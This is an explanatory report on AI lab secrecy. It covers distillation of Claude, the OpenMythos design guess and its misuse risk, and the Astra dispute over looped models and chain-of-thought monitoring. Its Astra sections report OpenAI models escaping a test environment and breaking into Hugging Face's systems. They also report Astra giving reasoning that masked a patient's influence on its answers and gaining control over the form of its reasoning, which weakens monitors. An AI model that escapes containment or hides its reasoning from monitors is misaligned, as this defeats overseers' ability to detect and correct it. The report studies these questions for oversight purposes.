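American companies say rivals are distilling their models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of them, and Epoch AI estimates that it may have collected 100 billion tokens. Anthropic's next account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reported much larger numbers.

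| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba also used Claude for its own research on model architecture, according to Anthropic. A capable assistant that can propose and test designs is probably more useful for that research than any single guess about how Claude works.

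These accusations come from a company that competes with the accused, and it used the first set to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Labs also routinely use distillation on their own models, and Fortune (2026) questioned where "industry standard practice begins". In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI support the general charge and go further, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. But the advisory has an error in its list of models that went into R1, which is a reason to be careful with its details.

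Distillation has limits too. Ho expects labs will still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. A company can also restrict access to its best model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users can reach. Distillation depends on a model's answers, and a guess about Mythos contains none of them, though it may look to a rival like the next best thing.

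### Departing staff and leaked code

Researchers who change jobs bring their new lab more information than a public guess could. They know which designs their old lab tried, which ones failed and roughly how much the successful ones helped. DeepSeek had to run experiments to learn that process rewards and tree search weren't working for it, and someone who had seen those methods fail elsewhere could have warned it beforehand. Epoch AI doubts that such moves favour the labs that are behind, though, because researchers also move to the richest labs, which pay more. It estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for purchasing power.

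In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked. Claude Code is the software around the model that gives Claude instructions and access to files, and carries out the commands Claude issues. Unlike OpenMythos, the leaked code was the real product, so rivals could see how Anthropic had solved practical problems. This has some value to them, because Cloutier and colleagues credit much of Anthropic's commercial success since 2025 to how well this software and the model work together. But the software doesn't contain the weights or explain how to train them, so someone who copied all of it would still need a model as good as Claude to run with it.

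### Reverse engineering and trade-secret law

US law generally allows a company to work out a competitor's design. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who obtains its secrets by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to keep a secret, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. A competitor that infers a looped design from published papers has therefore not misappropriated anything, even if the design matches Anthropic's exactly. If an Anthropic employee passed on the same design in breach of a duty of secrecy, both the employee and a rival who knowingly used it could be liable.

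Trade secret law protects only information that is not generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. If a correct reconstruction became common knowledge, the model's maker could lose that protection. An unconfirmed guess is less of a threat because outsiders can't tell which parts are true.

Distillation is harder to classify. A company's terms of service can forbid it, and Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms. Opening accounts under false names might also count as misrepresentation. But a company that sells a model's answers to the public may struggle to argue that those answers are secret. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that export controls don't cover distillation.

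### The case for guarding algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting a lab's ideas about how to build models was arguably even more urgent than protecting its weights. He argued that stealing those ideas could be worth as much to China as having ten times the computing power.

History offers some support for this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better methods made training about 3,360 times as efficient in roughly a decade, at the largest scale of computing. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and a group of smaller improvements contributed 2.6. That leaves a factor of 3,360 / (3.7 × 2.6), or about 350, for a single change of architecture, the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that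 reads text one word at a time. Ho warns that the estimate depends on extrapolating from small experiments to models that used about 100,000 times as much computing. But even if the true factor for transformers is only 35, a lab that had kept them to itself would have had an enormous advantage.

Google published the transformer, and its subsidiary DeepMind published the work on balancing model size and training data. Labs are now far more secretive, so the next idea of that importance might stay inside one company for a while. This may already have happened with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summary page describes them as "as big of an improvement as the Transformer" on some benchmarks, and OpenAI never published the recipe for o1.

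That secret didn't last long. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, an open-weight model matched o1 after eight and a half months. They find that this delay has roughly halved with each new generation of models, and conclude that "Nothing stays secret forever". Still, a lead of even a few months could be worth billions of dollars. They estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in yearly revenue since it released Claude Code in May 2025.

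Algorithmic secrets can be this valuable even though most published guesses reveal little. *SMELT* suggests that looping is more like the smaller improvements than like the transformer. A lab's secrets also include the exact settings, the failed experiments and the knowledge that a method works at full scale, none of which Gomez could put into OpenMythos. But if rivals learn from a credible insider report that OpenAI chose a looped design for its best model, they have good reason to think looping is worth the cost at a scale few of them could afford to test.

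## Whether published guesses help people misuse AI

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because the model could find and exploit flaws in other people's software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

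Two weeks later, Gomez announced OpenMythos. If Mythos is good at hacking because of its design, a correct reconstruction could undo the restriction. A hostile government or a criminal group could train its own version without filters or monitoring, and Gomez could not take the idea back. Even a partly wrong reconstruction could save a well-funded attacker some experiments.

A published guess about a model's design could help someone misuse AI only if the guess were right, or at least described something that works about as well. The attacker would need the computers, data and skill to train a model with that design, and lack only the design itself. There would also have to be no easier way to get the same ability.

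### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a publication is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used this idea in a 2024 report on open-weight models. As NTIA's *Background* chapter explains, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are closed.
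- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It comes on top of the risk from weights that are already public.

A design without weights can do much less than the models NTIA had in mind, but the same comparisons apply. The added risk from OpenMythos depends on how much more an attacker could do with it than with the papers Gomez drew on, the models that companies sell and the open-weight models that anyone can download. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

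NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights. A guess at a model's design reveals far less than its weights do, so the case for restricting guesses looks weaker still. However, NTIA was judging the models of 2024, and models have since become much better at automated hacking, which its *Public Safety* chapter already treated as one of its two main concerns. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. That evaluation measured the model's capability, not how much someone could gain by reading about its design.

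There is little direct evidence on whether published guesses help people misuse AI. NTIA pointed out that researchers can study only models that already exist, so they may not find evidence of a risk until after the release that caused it. Nobody is known to have trained a large version of OpenMythos, so any estimate of its marginal risk has to be based on what an attacker would need.

### What the design would contribute

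The guess is probably wrong in at least some details, but an attacker, like a competitor, would care more about whether the technique works. Even if it does, it would not turn an ordinary model into an expert hacker, since looping saved less than a fifth of the computing in the *SMELT* experiments. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning, and does not mention its architecture.

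The lead was also fairly short. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, or working attacks on known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the trend continued, typical leading models would match Mythos Preview around November 2026. So even if a secret design explained the whole lead, knowing it would have saved others months rather than years. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which suggests that another lab had got close on its own.

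OpenMythos also leaves out the training that would make a model useful to a hacker. Its script trains on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. A model trained that way would learn to continue text, but it would need much more training on programming and on long tasks with tools to become a capable agent.

### The cost of training a large version

The largest OpenMythos configuration has a trillion parameters and up to 64 loops. If it used 5% of its weights for each token, as Gomez guesses Mythos does, that would be 50 billion. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token each time the model uses a weight. If nearly all the active weights are in the looped block, then

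operations ≈ 6 × active weights × loops × tokens.

Gomez's script for the 3-billion-parameter version uses ten tokens per parameter. The same ratio gives 10 trillion tokens for the largest version, so the total is

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 64 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about 133 million chip-hours, or about 18 months on 10,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $270 million to $400 million.

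The result depends heavily on the number of loops and the amount of text.

| Loops | Training tokens | Operations | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | $270–400 million |
| 64 | 500 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | $13–20 million |
| 2 | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | $8–13 million |

A rich criminal group could afford the cheaper versions, so cost alone does not rule out misuse. But they would probably be poor value, because an attacker could spend $10 million and get a model worse than one that is free to download. Training on 500 billion tokens would provide half a token per parameter, far less than developers normally use. The version with two loops would use about a seventh of the computing in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, and anyone can already download an open-weight model that matches o1.

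These figures also cover only one successful run, and leave out failed attempts, staff, data, and the later training that would teach the model to program and use tools. A government could pay for all this, but if it had people able to do the work, they could also read the papers Gomez used.

### Finding flaws with ordinary models

Using a model that someone else has already trained is cheaper. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested the publicly available GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. The flaws were in five pieces of software, and the software's makers had already fixed them. Each model had three attempts at each case, using a free coding program called opencode.

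| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | found in 3 of 3 | found in 3 of 3 |
| Botan | found in 3 of 3 | found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | found in 3 of 3 | found in 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL | partial | partial |

"Partial" means the model produced useful leads but did not identify the flaw. In wolfSSL, for example, the best run flagged a missing check in the right part of the code but was wrong about what the check was for. Scanning one file cost less than $30.

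Three attempts give little evidence of how reliably a model recognises a flaw. A model that finds a given flaw half the time has a one in eight chance of finding it in all three attempts, and the same chance of missing it in all three. The results are still good evidence that public models can recognise some of these flaws.

Vidoc also made the task easier by telling the models which file to examine, and its prompts included line numbers. In a discussion of such replications on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter argued that hints like these give away part of the answer, and another asked whether anyone knew what instructions Anthropic had given Mythos. Vidoc explains in an appendix that the model being tested chose the line numbers itself when it divided the file into sections, which separate copies of it then examined. This answers the complaint about line numbers,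 but Vidoc still chose files that it knew contained a serious flaw.

That hint could save an attacker a lot of money. Scanning 10,000 files at up to $30 each could cost as much as $300,000, and someone would still have to check the results. Vidoc's FreeBSD file had 42 sections. If one section in ten produced a false alarm, that file alone would produce about four. Vidoc reports how often the models found the known flaws but does not count their false alarms.

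Another security company, AISLE, gave its models even more help by showing them the relevant pieces of code, and all eight caught the FreeBSD flaw, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Vidoc sells tools that find and fix flaws, and it concludes that such tools matter more than access to Mythos.

Building an attack is a separate step from finding or explaining a flaw. Vidoc did not try to reproduce the FreeBSD attack that Anthropic described, which gave an outsider full control of the machine. Models seem to differ much more at this step. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed only two. In a May report, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview beat every other model it evaluated on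 three tests of exploit building.

Epoch AI similarly considers Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits but is unsure how much better it is at finding flaws. The 21 organisations in its sample recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A penetration tester writing in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* thinks this result is real but not decisive, since Firefox and Palo Alto Networks had the opposite experience.

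Attackers therefore already had cheap help finding flaws when OpenMythos appeared. Mythos gave its users a real advantage in building exploits, but that advantage required access to a trained model. OpenMythos was an untrained copy of a possible design, so it did not bring attackers much closer to having one.

### Bomb designs rebuilt from public sources

Outsiders have worked out dangerous secrets from public information before. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. When they proposed a test, experienced designers told them what the result would have been. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

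In 1979 the US government sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine, to stop it from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced it together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The judge accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but blocked its publication because it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, and the article came out in November.

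Both cases show that keeping documents secret does not stop capable people from working out what is in them. The judge's reasoning also fits the most plausible worry about OpenMythos, which is that a publication useless to nearly everyone can still help a few organisations that have everything else they need. When the government went to court, it showed readers that Morland was on the right track. Anthropic would risk sending a similar signal if it tried to have OpenMythos removed. It did not take that risk when it demanded the removal of copies of the leaked Claude Code, because it had already confirmed that the leak was real.

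But the comparison with AI fails in several ways. The physicists in the experiment could check their ideas with calculations and with experts who knew the answers, whereas Gomez had no one to confirm which parts of OpenMythos were right. A bomb design is also useful only for making bombs, while a looped transformer could be trained for harmless tasks such as writing poetry. Most importantly, the design is a much smaller part of the work in AI. Much of it is already in published papers, and builders lack the computing power, the data and the knowledge of how to train the model. A country that wants a bomb also needs material that is hard to make, but once it had that material, it could follow the physicists' design.

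AI is more worrying than nuclear bombs in one respect, because anyone can copy trained weights at almost no cost, while each new bomb needs its own nuclear material. If a single rich group trained a dangerous model and shared it, attackers who couldn't afford the training could still use the model, so the high cost of training is not enough protection.

### When publication favours attackers or defenders

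Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest judging such cases by asking whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it, and then asking the same about defenders. They also ask whether a good defence exists and is easy to spread.

Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders depends on the field. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a programmer can fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. Instructions for enriching uranium help attackers, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often closer to the uranium case than researchers assume. If criminals use AI to fake a chief executive's voice, for example, no simple update will stop people from trusting voices.

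They argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. For OpenMythos, this would be a group that can train a trillion-parameter model but can't put together a design from published papers. A few such groups may exist, but it is hard to think of one. Less skilled people usually get more help from code than from a paper, and weights help people who can't afford training. OpenMythos offers code without weights, so it saves its users some programming, which is the cheapest part of building a model.

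The guess does little for defenders either. Someone fixing a browser needs to know where the flaws are, and knowing whether the model that found them was looped doesn't help. The guess seems to have little effect on security either way, so the framework gives no strong reason to publish or suppress it.

A published design could help attackers more when training was cheaper. In 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of its largest GPT-2 models because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University trained their own version and published it. With a model that small, a published design could give someone most of what they needed to reproduce it. Training costs are falling, so the same could become true of larger models. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run that costs $270–400 million today would cost $10–15 million in three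 years. By then attackers would probably have better open-weight models to choose from, but a design that is harmless to publish now would still be public.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this defence of OpenMythos. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication by saying that someone else would publish it or that it adds little to existing papers. This conflicts with judging each publication only by its marginal risk, because each small step can look harmless even if the steps add up to something dangerous.

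Their test is a good one, and guesses like OpenMythos still seem to pass it. If everyone who combined published papers into a possible design released the result, attackers would have hundreds of untrained designs and no good way to choose among them. A rule of publishing everything about closed models would be much riskier because it would also cover a training recipe leaked by an employee, which could save an attacker years of failed experiments.

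### Attacks on the model itself

Knowing how a model or its safeguards work can help an attacker look for weak points, though a wrong guess about the architecture would mostly waste the attacker's time. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good warning against relying on secrecy, but it applies only partly to AI, because a model has no secret key that makes the rest safe to reveal. A model's safeguards sometimes fail, and keeping their details private can give the company time to improve them.

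### Malware behind famous names

People who download software because of a famous model's name already face a more ordinary danger, which is malware. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that within 48 hours of the Claude Code leak in March 2026, criminals had set up GitHub repositories that offered the "leaked" code but contained malware. One program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and another let the criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Some of these repositories appeared near the top of Google's results.

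Trend Micro, a security company, found 104 repositories with related names created within a week of the leak. It says it confirmed that three spread malware, although it names only two. The others may have been harmless copies or jokes, so the dangerous share could be small. The same criminals had probably been running the scheme since February under more than 25 brand names, including a fake Claude Opus 4.6. The company wrote that the criminals needed the hype rather than the source code itself.

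Morphisec, another security company, later found password-stealing malware in a GitHub project called "Claude Opus 5 Free Desktop", which promised free access to a paid model. None of the lures that Trend Micro names imitates Mythos or OpenMythos, and there is no sign that Gomez's code is malicious. Still, a model that most people can't use makes a good lure, and articles saying that someone has "recreated" it give people a reason to look for a download. The criminals had plenty of other names to use, so OpenMythos probably adds little to the total harm.

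People can identify some of these fakes by file size. The archives in Trend Micro's report were between 78 and 167 megabytes. At two bytes per weight, the largest could hold about 84 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest OpenMythos version has. A trillion-parameter model would be two terabytes, about 12,000 times the size of that archive. A file this small can't contain Mythos, though it could still be a genuine program that connects to a model elsewhere.

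## When the architecture matters for oversight: the GPT-6 Astra dispute

Details of a model's design that are nearly useless to an attacker can still matter to the people who supervise the model. Those people rely heavily on its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators, among them Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, depended on the models' written reasoning to learn what had happened. If a model could do more of its reasoning before writing anything, investigators would have less evidence in a case like this.

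### The report and the reply

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Mowshowitz quotes parts of the article in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). A person with knowledge of Astra's development told the outlet that models built this way reveal less of their thinking, which makes them harder to monitor. The article added that this was not necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself and, as *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out, that OpenAI was restricting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

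Most of the first reactions focused on the alarming part of the report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Greenblatt said it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is the field's word for internal states that a model can reason with but people can't read. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the news very bad if true, and noted that it had come earlier than in the project's scenario *AI 2027*, where a fictional company adopts neuralese in March 2027.

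The red line had a precedent in a July 2025 position paper, in which about forty researchers called readable chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to measure and report how well their models could be monitored. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

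Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture, which he said he would write about soon. Larsen called the depth estimate great news because the increase in hidden computation seemed minor.

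Kahn reported in Fortune that Pachocki had also said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture. In the post itself, Pachocki promises only to write about the other reasons. He did so on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives three reasons why monitoring is weakening but no details of the architecture. He had probably never offered to share the loop count that some readers were waiting for.

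### What is confirmed, reported and inferred

OpenAI has not said whether Astra is looped. Tomek Korbak, who works on alignment there, wrote that the day a leading lab trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at full scale would be one of the darkest in AI, and that that day had not come. Another employee, Micah Carroll, denied that OpenAI was using neuralese models. Both statements could be true of a model with no loop. They could also be true of a model that loops twice, because "recurrent" can also mean a model that carries a hidden state from one token to the next for as long as it runs.

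Later accounts were less careful. Kahn stated as fact that OpenAI had used the method, and Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI says Astra uses a limited amount of it. Pachocki, Korbak and Carroll do not say that Astra loops in the posts Mowshowitz quotes.

Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops its layers, citing the report, looping's good results in published research, and Pachocki's statement about depth. The third reason is weak, and Raschka concedes that the statement could just mean OpenAI used twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI has also never published GPT-4's depth. If, for illustration, GPT-4 ran 100 layers per token, Astra could run anywhere from 50 to 200, which would fit 50 layers looped four times, 100 looped twice or 200 run once. The ratio rules out very deep looping but is little evidence for a shallow loop over none.

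| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI, in the system card |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in a post on X |
| It is a looped transformer | A person cited by The Information |
| It loops three or four times | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | An inference that OpenAI rejects |

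### Why depth affects what a model has to write

An ordinary transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes another token, because a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token the model has written. If a calculation has seven steps, each depending on the one before, a model that can do three steps per token has to write down a result after the third step and another after the sixth, and a monitor can read both. A model that can do seven steps per token can write the answer straight away, though it may still show its working because it learned to do so in training.

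*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026), turns this idea into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the last, that a model can complete between one readable point and the next. Operations that run in parallel don't add to it. To keep different designs comparable, each operation can combine at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps (two pairs at once, then the two sums), and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n.

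A clever mathematician might always find a shorter way to compute the same thing, so in practice the researchers calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 for the version with a billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The amount of text matters very little. For the largest model the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens),

so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

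The result depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to whoever does the calculation. Redwood Research proposed a stricter rule. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them by imitating material people can understand, if the model has gained no new tokens without such a meaning, and if nobody has altered it to treat the tokens as another kind of data. They still count after later training, even if that training makes the text illegible in practice. The rule is deliberately permissive so that a company can work out a model's depth before training it. A low depth figure therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader can understand the chain of thought.

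### Looping 32 layers twice

Redwood Research gives a rough formula for a standard transformer, which also works as a way to compare looped and unlooped designs:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Take a model with a width of 4,096 and a text of 65,536 tokens. The logarithms are 12 and 16, so each layer adds 48 + 16 + 17 = 81 steps. If the model repeats all its layers, the total is multiplied by the number of loops.

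| Design | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, run once | 32 | 32 | 2,592 |
| 32 layers, looped twice | 32 | 64 | 5,184 |
| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 64 | 5,184 |
| 32 layers, looped 16 times | 32 | 512 | 41,472 |

The second and third designs have the same depth. By this measure, someone who is comfortable supervising an ordinary 64-layer model has no reason to worry more about a 32-layer model looped twice. The looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, since reusing the same weights restricts what the second pass can do. But the small model in the last row would pass a depth of 17,000 at its seventh loop, and according to Redwood Research, no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text is deeper than that.

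Looping also adds less opaque depth than some other designs. In Coconut, an experimental method from Meta, the model feeds its final internal state back in as its next input instead of writing a word. If it does this 1,000 times in a row, its opaque depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

Absolute counts of serial operations are hard to compare because people count in different ways. The researcher Fabien Roger put GPT-3 at about 400 serial operations per token, while Redwood Research's formula gives roughly 8,000, based on the model's 96 layers, width of 12,288 and 2,048-token context window. Some designs also get misleading scores. Redwood Research considers the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in its own definition, since it comes from long chains of operations that do very little computing. Pachocki avoided the problem of units by giving a ratio, but outsiders can't turn it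 into a number they can check because the depth of the comparison model is secret. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research suggests using an open-weight model as the baseline instead.

### Could OpenAI raise the loop count later?

Greenblatt welcomed the depth figure but pointed out that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. The two 64-layer designs in the example differ mainly in how easily a company can make them deeper. Doubling the depth of the ordinary model requires adding 64 layers and training them, whereas the looped model can run the same weights four times instead of twice, perhaps after a little extra training. A competitor's success might be enough to persuade a company to make that change.

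Greenblatt wanted to know whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth and get better results. A related question was whether the design would make it natural to increase the depth of later models. Pachocki's figure describes the models' current depth, so it doesn't resolve either question.

It is unclear whether the dial would work. Geiping and colleagues could run their looped model for 64 passes, twice its average in training. Fu and colleagues (2026) had less success, according to the research survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* Their ordinary looped models, with 318 million parameters, got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A stabilised version could be trained with up to twelve loops, but its performance became unpredictable when it ran more loops than in training. If this also holds for very large models,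 OpenAI would have to deliberately train for a high loop count. Nobody outside the leading labs has tested this at that scale.

Pachocki also didn't specify whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. In most looped models this makes no difference, but it can if the model saves memory by sharing its cache between passes, as Geiping and colleagues tried. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token and keeps only five sets of cache entries. The sixth pass overwrites the entries from the first, so the next token's first pass reads the previous token's sixth-pass entries. A late result has reached an early pass without becoming a word, and this can happen again at every token. The longest hidden path grows by about five passes each time, so after 1,000 tokens it would be about 5,000 passes long, even though no token had more than ten.

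Nothing suggests that Astra does this. If it did, the statement about GPT-4 would be badly misleading, and Nanbeige LLM Lab found that a shared cache made looping less useful. Still, a figure for depth per token does not rule it out, while a sentence or two from OpenAI about the cache would.

### Tests without written reasoning

After Astra's release, an independent tester tried to measure directly how much OpenAI's models could work out without writing down their reasoning. Each problem was a randomly generated chain of small calculations. Four variables started with given values, each line changed one of them using the others, and the model had to give only the final value of one variable. The tester instructed the models not to reason in writing and checked that they had used no reasoning tokens.

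The chain length at which Astra was right half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. But on some long, simple chains, Astra seemed to predict the result by statistical shortcuts without doing every step, so the tester wrote new versions with operations that leave fewer patterns to exploit, such as swapping values. All the models did worse on those, and Astra's lead over the others shrank to about threefold.

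The UK AI Security Institute found a larger gap in tests that OpenAI published in the system card. The institute used competition mathematics problems and measured their difficulty by how long people take to solve them. Without written reasoning, Astra solved half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes, which makes the gap a factor of 8.6. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. That objection doesn't apply to freshly generated arithmetic, so the improvement is probably real even if 8.6 is too high.

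These results are compatible with a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, although they seem to conflict with it at first. Two models within that range can differ from each other by a factor of four, if one has half GPT-4's depth and the other has double. Better training may also teach a model to do more in the same number of steps.

Depth may also have a disproportionate effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open-weight models which suggest that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would double the task length ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 times, making it about six times as long. However, the experiments had several confounding factors, and a repeated layer probably helps less than a new one. Redwood Research says that doubling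 depth through looping would equal years of depth growth in ordinary models.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, had been asking specialists in circuit complexity about limits on depth. He reported their view that such a limit has to be very low to achieve much, and he thought a limit in the hundreds would restrict very little.

Depth is most useful as an early warning about designs that would multiply hidden computation many times over. It is a poor guide to how models of similar depth differ in ability. Direct tests measure those differences better, but they can't identify the cause. Two loops could explain a fourfold lead on mental arithmetic about as well as a larger model and better training data could.

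### What OpenAI found, and its denial

OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, two days after the report. To measure monitorability, OpenAI had Astra do a task and then asked a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done. In one kind of test, the researchers added a hint to the problem, and the monitor had to judge whether the hint affected the answer. Some monitors saw only the chain of thought, some saw only the actions and final output, and some saw everything.

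Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning, which was sometimes empty. Much of the gap disappeared when the two models wrote equally long chains of thought, but it remained in a few tests. In one of these, which used health questions, the patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while those that saw everything generally did worse.

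OpenAI also tests how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control the form of its reasoning probably can't make it misleading either. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and Astra reached 60.9%.

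One might expect these findings from a model that can compute more before it writes, but OpenAI denies that architecture is the cause. Korbak attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* also reports. Pachocki gives three causes in the essay. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning it tries not to supervise. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has made models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

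OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card. It is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning, and it has some evidence for this. Control increased during reinforcement learning, when the design would normally stay the same, so something in the training must have contributed. But OpenAI also found that control correlates with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning, which extra depth should improve. The card has no comparable argument for ruling out architecture as a cause of the shorter chains of thought, which account for most of the decline.

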